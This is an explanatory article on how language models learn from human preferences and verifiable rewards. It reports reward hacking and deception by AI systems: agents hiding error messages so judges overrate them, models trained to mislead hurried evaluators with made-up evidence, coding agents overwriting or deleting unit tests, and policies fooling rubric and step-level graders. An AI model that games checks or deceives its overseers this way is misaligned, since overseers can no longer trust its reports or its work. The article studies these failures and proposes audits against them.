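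Agreement also depends on the question. In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, people agreed 70 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86 percent on which was less harmful. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56 percent of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68 percent of 75 cases. They did so in 59 percent of the cases where they had first reported only a slight preference.

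Random errors do limited harm. If all labellers applied the same standard and made errors independently, 73 percent agreement would mean that each was wrong 16 percent of the time, but a majority of three would be wrong only 7 percent of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most labellers make.

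### Long, confident and agreeable answers

The best-known habit is a preference for long answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained chat models on a reward that depended only on answer length. This reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over supervised finetuning. The human preference for length can be weak. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The two findings are compatible because training reinforces anything that raises the score, and adding words is easy.

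Reward models can favour concise answers as well as wordy ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several models on school mathematics. An older one, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 84 percent of the time when that answer was wordy but only 50 percent when it was concise. A newer model with 8 billion parameters picked it 56 percent of the time when it was wordy and 81 percent when it was concise. The researchers' correction raised the newer model's accuracy on wordy correct answers to 76 percent.

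People also tend to approve flawed answers that sound confident or agree with them. Agreeing with a user who needs correcting is called sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 higher. Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β):

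| KL penalty | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| β = 1 | 23% |
| β = 0.1 | 65% |
| β = 0.05 | 93% |

To measure how common this tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added hints such as "I think the answer is X". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, which would be 0.2 in the example. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and training would also push the model to exploit the detector's errors.

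The best reply to the charge that people teach models to flatter comes from Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how far the answers in three sets of human comparisons went in agreeing with the user. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

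| Source of the comparisons | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Anthropic's dataset) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Labellers in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right, which is evidence against the idea that people generally want flattery. But a small gap isn't reassuring by itself, since the 55–45 split in the example is only 10 points. The differences between the datasets are more encouraging, because they suggest that developers can reduce the problem by changing who judges and what they are asked.

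### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

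The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

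User ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The case shows the danger of giving them too much weight, but it doesn't show that every learned reward must have this fault.

### The hand in front of the camera

Even unbiased judges can be misled if they don't see enough. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

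Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general case where the judge sees less than the agent. They assume that the judge forms a belief about what happened and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected reward under that belief. Training on these judgements maximises how good the behaviour looks to the judge.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that installation works half the time, and that success is worth 6, not trying 0, and a failure with an error message −2. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the log is empty, the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A trusting judge puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 percent, and a suspicious one at 60 percent.

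| What the agent does | True average reward | As the trusting judge sees it | As the suspicious judge sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | **2.0** | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | **2.75** | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

An agent trained on the trusting judge's comparisons learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes the judge overestimate its performance. A judge who is too suspicious can cause the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real reward to prove that it did well. For instance, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, the agent may learn to produce long logs that the user doesn't want.

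The researchers proved that these are the only two ways to go wrong when what happened fully determines what the judge sees. A policy that is best by the learned reward but not by the true one shows at least one of the two faults when compared with any truly best policy that the learned reward ranks lower. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same judgements.

A learner that knew what the judge saw and believed could take both into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where the usual method had failed. Their learner found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the comparisons didn't contain the necessary information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The researchers also gave the learner the judge's exact beliefs, which nobody could do for real people. Showing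 judges more is simpler when possible, as it was with the white lines.

### Judges in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which the judges had access to the evidence but little time to check it. Thirty-five people saw a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The models had about 7 billion parameters. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

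| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in people's approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. With the specific reward, people misjudged 58.5 percent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly more time than before on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

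The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. Their arguments used more convincing made-up evidence and contained fewer contradictions. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that judges wrote. One program passed every test its judge tried but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

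When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the problem. The programming result is less direct evidence about learned rewards, because the reward was a program's success on the two easiest tests, which stood in for human judgement. More time or better tools might have helped the judges. But approval also rose while accuracy fell in Wang's 2026 experiments with AI judges, so the pattern isn't limited to hurried people or to models from 2024.

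### Three groups, one score

People who see everything and make no mistakes can still want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found clear disagreement on 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in another. In a sample of these, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, rather than just errors. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly in the disputed pairs as in the pairs people agreed on.

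Suppose 100 labellers compare three replies to someone who is grieving, one secular, one religious and one balanced between the two:

| Labellers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Secular | Balanced | Religious |
| 30 | Religious | Balanced | Secular |
| 15 | Balanced | Religious | Secular |

The secular reply wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. The balanced reply wins 45 percent against the secular one and 70 percent against the religious one, an average of 57.5 percent. The religious reply averages 37.5 percent. A reward model fitted to these results scores the secular reply 0.14, the balanced reply 0.20 and the religious reply −0.34. The balanced reply therefore ranks highest, although only 15 people put it first and 55 put the secular one first. With a weak enough KL penalty, the policy would give nearly everyone the balanced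 reply.

An option's average share of wins is its Borda count, which is also used as a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by this count if there are unlimited comparisons of random pairs and the model can represent any scores.

The reward therefore depends on which options people compare. Without the religious reply, the secular one would beat the balanced one by 55 to 45. Labellers can also gain by lying. If 10 of the 55 who prefer the secular reply to the balanced one claimed to like the balanced reply least, its average would fall to 52.5 percent and the secular reply would win.

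A comparison also doesn't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. If 80 percent of users each lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20 percent each gain 20, mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but it loses 80 percent of the comparisons. If each person answers consistently, no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

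One defence of the Borda count is that no group in the grief example ranks the balanced reply last, while 45 people rank the secular one last. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted reward ranks options by average benefit if individual differences from that average follow the same random distribution for every option. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, because a small group with very strong preferences may want something dangerous.

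### Several scores, or a different vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer. In their test, an ordinary reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

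Other researchers model people separately. *PEBS* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may not match any real one, so it adjusts the scores for each rater while still sharing information between raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a reward function for each labeller and then selects a jury from them. The results so far are limited. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), splitting 21 labellers into two groups gave accuracies of 53.2 and 52.7 percent, against 52.1 percent for one pooled model, all close to chance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models do poorly at predicting what individual users want.

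Voting theory suggests changing how the preferences are combined. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that this gives the best possible worst-case guarantee on people's average benefit, and reports more negative results for RLHF. But in the grief example, Nash learning would always choose the secular reply, which 45 people ranked last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can give countless answers and changes as data comes in.

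No way of combining preferences helps if people never see the answer they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41 percent of people. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", which is much easier than introducing a new voting rule, raised this to 60 percent.

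### The case for one score

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on the labellers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between labellers who apply the designer's standards, labellers whose judgements are evidence about some question, and labellers who have the authority to decide. If a company has written rules for its model's behaviour and asks labellers to apply them, a labeller who disagrees has probably misread the rules, and a single score is appropriate. Weighting groups of labellers differently makes more sense when their judgements are evidence or they have the authority to decide, as might be the case for how to console a grieving person.

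Using one score also lets the reward model train on everyone's comparisons, whereas separate models would each train on only part of the data. Many differences in taste don't need a separate reward, since a user who wants short answers can ask for them.

Fitting a model to each user may also make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user's profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. A reward learned from one user's ratings could increase it further, because the reward would include that user's taste for agreement, with no other judges' ratings to offset it.

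## Is a learned reward still needed when a program can check the result?

For tasks where people rarely disagree about whether a result is right, such as writing a program but not consoling someone who is grieving, developers can use a verifiable reward. A program computes this reward by running tests, comparing an answer with a key or checking a proof, so developers need neither comparisons nor a reward model. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Like other hand-written rewards, though, a checking program has gaps.

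### One coding task

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a small exercise from the model's training data. The task is to write a program that stores words and their definitions. After someone adds "Apple", looking it up should return its definition, while looking up "Banana" should return a message that there is no such entry. Reinforcement learning on a task like this works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 programs, reasoning in text before each one.
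2. A computer runs each program on a set of test cases. The reward is 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.
3. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. If 4 of the 16 programs pass, each of those gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.
4. The update makes the tokens in the passing programs more likely, including the reasoning that led to them.

If all 16 programs pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not always.

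### The turning point

DeepSeek first applied this method to a model without supervised finetuning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total, and nobody had to judge any of them. The model's reasoning grew longer, and it checked its own work more often. DeepSeek had avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing.

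R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. Supervised finetuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with program checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Supervised finetuning on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning samples kept because their answers were correct, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
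4. Another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards from preference models only in the last 400.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. It used the reward model only briefly because longer training on it led to over-optimisation, with the reward rising while performance on programming contests fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that preference rewards were feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

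DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read. Some choices therefore still depended on what readers wanted, although the model is known for its use of program checks in training.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A program could pass both tests in the dictionary exercise by returning the definition of "Apple" when asked for "Apple" and the error message for anything else. It would store nothing, yet earn the same reward as a working dictionary. More tests would catch this trick, but no list of tests covers every possible input.

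In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in logic puzzles. Each puzzle described some trains, labelled them eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. These lists passed a checker that only tested whether every train got the right label.

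To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since only a real rule would still work after the renaming. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced lists of names, while models without that training produced none. There were 40 lists on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. For GPT-5-mini, the number rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as the researchers allowed it more reasoning.

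Those models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. A gap opened between the reward and performance on the renamed puzzles when they used the simple checker, but it stayed near zero when the checker renamed the trains.

Hard tasks are worse, probably because the model finds the rule less often. Suppose a model lists names in 1 percent of its answers, and the checker accepts both lists and rules. If the model finds the rule 20 percent of the time, lists make up 5 percent of the accepted answers. If it finds the rule 0.2 percent of the time, they make up 83 percent, so training mostly reinforces listing.

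Helff and colleagues cite reports of cruder tricks by coding agents, such as overwriting unit tests, deleting the checks inside them, or ending a program early so that it counted as a pass. As in the boat race, the designers rewarded something that usually goes with success, and the agents learned to get the reward without succeeding. One advantage of a programmed check over a learned reward is that a programmer who understands the exploit can often block it directly. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with complicated code, which confused the language model that formed part of the checker. Adding one check on style stopped this.

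Researchers disagree about how serious checker errors are. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training tolerates error rates of up to 20 percent and any cheating comes from the starting model, and another in which training amplifies cheating. Both could be right about different errors, because a systematic error rewards the same trick every time, while random errors don't consistently favour any behaviour. In experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with wrongly accepted answers as with wrongly rejected ones.

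### Rubrics

Many questions, including most medical ones, have no single answer that a program can check a response against. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question. Each criterion is essential (weight 1), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). A second model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the weight of all the criteria. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one earns 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76.

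The grader can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, which worked slightly better. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on plain ratings | 23.9% |
| On ratings that used a reference answer | 31.7% |
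| On rubrics written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| On rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| On rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but so did simply showing the grader a reference answer. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in both training and the main tests.

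Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far such a grader can be trusted. For both medicine and science, they trained the same model twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the grader had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

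With the weak grader, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements.

Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, strong judges preferred its answers only if they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's answers. The rubrics mostly rewarded including things, so the trained model covered more points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric has the same weakness as a test suite, because training can worsen whatever its author left out.

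### Judges that reason first

A reward model can also write out its reasoning before giving a score. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a rubric for a chat question, or solves a mathematics problem itself, before judging the answers. It learns first from examples of good reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, with a verifiable reward for its judgements. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found that letting such a model reason for longer could make its scores more accurate.

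In their gold-judge experiments, Liu and colleagues tested whether judges benefit from reasoning itself or only from having explicit criteria. They gave non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge, but policies trained with those judges still scored poorly with the gold judge. Policies trained with judges that reasoned for longer scored higher.

The tricks these policies used on the gold judge also worked on other judges. One policy with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time at creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public test judged by GPT-4.1. Running the reasoning judges also took as many machines as training the policy.

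### Scoring every step

A program that checks only the final answer accepts a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. Process reward models address this by scoring each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or unclear, and a model learned to predict the labels. A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score drops to 0.06.

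To compare kinds of feedback fairly, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Their large process reward model, used in place of human labellers, labelled the solutions step by step and as a whole, while a program labelled them by checking the final answer. Each small reward model then picked the best of 500 solutions to new problems. Step labels worked best with every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than the answer check, so in this experiment a learned reward model provided more useful training labels than a program did.

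Lightman and colleagues used process reward models only to choose among finished solutions. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two open process reward models, each as the only reward for training a policy. With one, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43 percent of the gain in reward, which means that much of the gain came from style. The other model scored a solution by its worst step, and the policy learned to write only a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence earned a perfect score because it contained no mistakes.

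The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were very hard for it, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. A stronger policy might do better, but the experiment shows that a step-level reward can fail badly without a check on the final answer.

### How developers combine them in 2026

Developers combine supervised finetuning, preference training and RLVR in different orders. DeepSeek-R1's developers used preference rewards last, while Olmo 3's developers trained on preferences with DPO before RLVR.

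As Lambert describes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, are trained using specialist teacher models. After shared supervised finetuning, developers train a separate teacher for each domain with further finetuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teachers assign to each token. Developers can therefore train a mathematics teacher with program checks and a writing teacher with preferences, without one reward interfering with the other.

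Reinforcement learning now takes much more computing than it did for R1. Lambert compares it with pretraining, in hours of processor time:

| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 5% |
| Beam (Reflection), October 2026 | over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines), November 2026 | about 400%, partly estimated |

These ratios overstate the share of actual calculation, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in late 2026, up from 5 percent in early 2024, and pretraining at 7 percent, down from 67 percent.

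None of these figures separates program checks from learned rewards. DeepSeek disclosed that it used preference rewards in only 400 steps, but not how much of R1's 41,000 processor-hours those steps took. For the leading closed models, the number of human comparisons and their weight in the final reward are not public.

Computing time is also a poor measure of how much preferences matter, since a short final stage can set the tone of every reply. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* calls human annotations the gold standard for capturing human values, and describes program checks as reliable but limited to domains where correctness can be verified externally. Tone, helpfulness, persuasiveness and judgement in open-ended work still depend on human comparisons, or on AI judges that people have to check. Even instructions a program can verify may need a learned reward,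 because a program can count the words in a reply but can't judge whether the reply is useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) cites developers who added preference models or AI judges for this reason, which required more computation.

### A test for choosing a reward

The training record can't tell a developer whether a checker is good enough, because a wrongly accepted answer gets the same reward as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this and recommends having some answers audited for correctness. A developer could proceed as follows:

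1. **Try to cheat.** Before training, write answers that pass the check without doing the task, such as the two-word dictionary. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends generating many odd inputs automatically and comparing a strict version of the checker with a lenient one.
2. **Audit what passes.** Train briefly, then have people who know the task examine a random sample of accepted answers. If they find nothing wrong in 300, the true rate of bad answers is probably below 1 percent.
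3. **Try to write down what went wrong.** If the auditors can state the fault as a rule that a program can apply, fix the checker and audit again. If they can recognise the fault but not define it, use a learned reward.
4. **Compare answers that pass.** If people consistently prefer some of them for reasons that matter to users, add a learned reward that ranks only the passing answers. Otherwise the program is enough.

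For a function that sorts a list, the developer will probably end up using only a program. For a letter of complaint, a program can check the length and the order number, but people will have to judge whether the letter is firm without being rude. In both cases the developer needs to repeat the audit during training, because a stronger policy may find tricks that weren't in the first sample.
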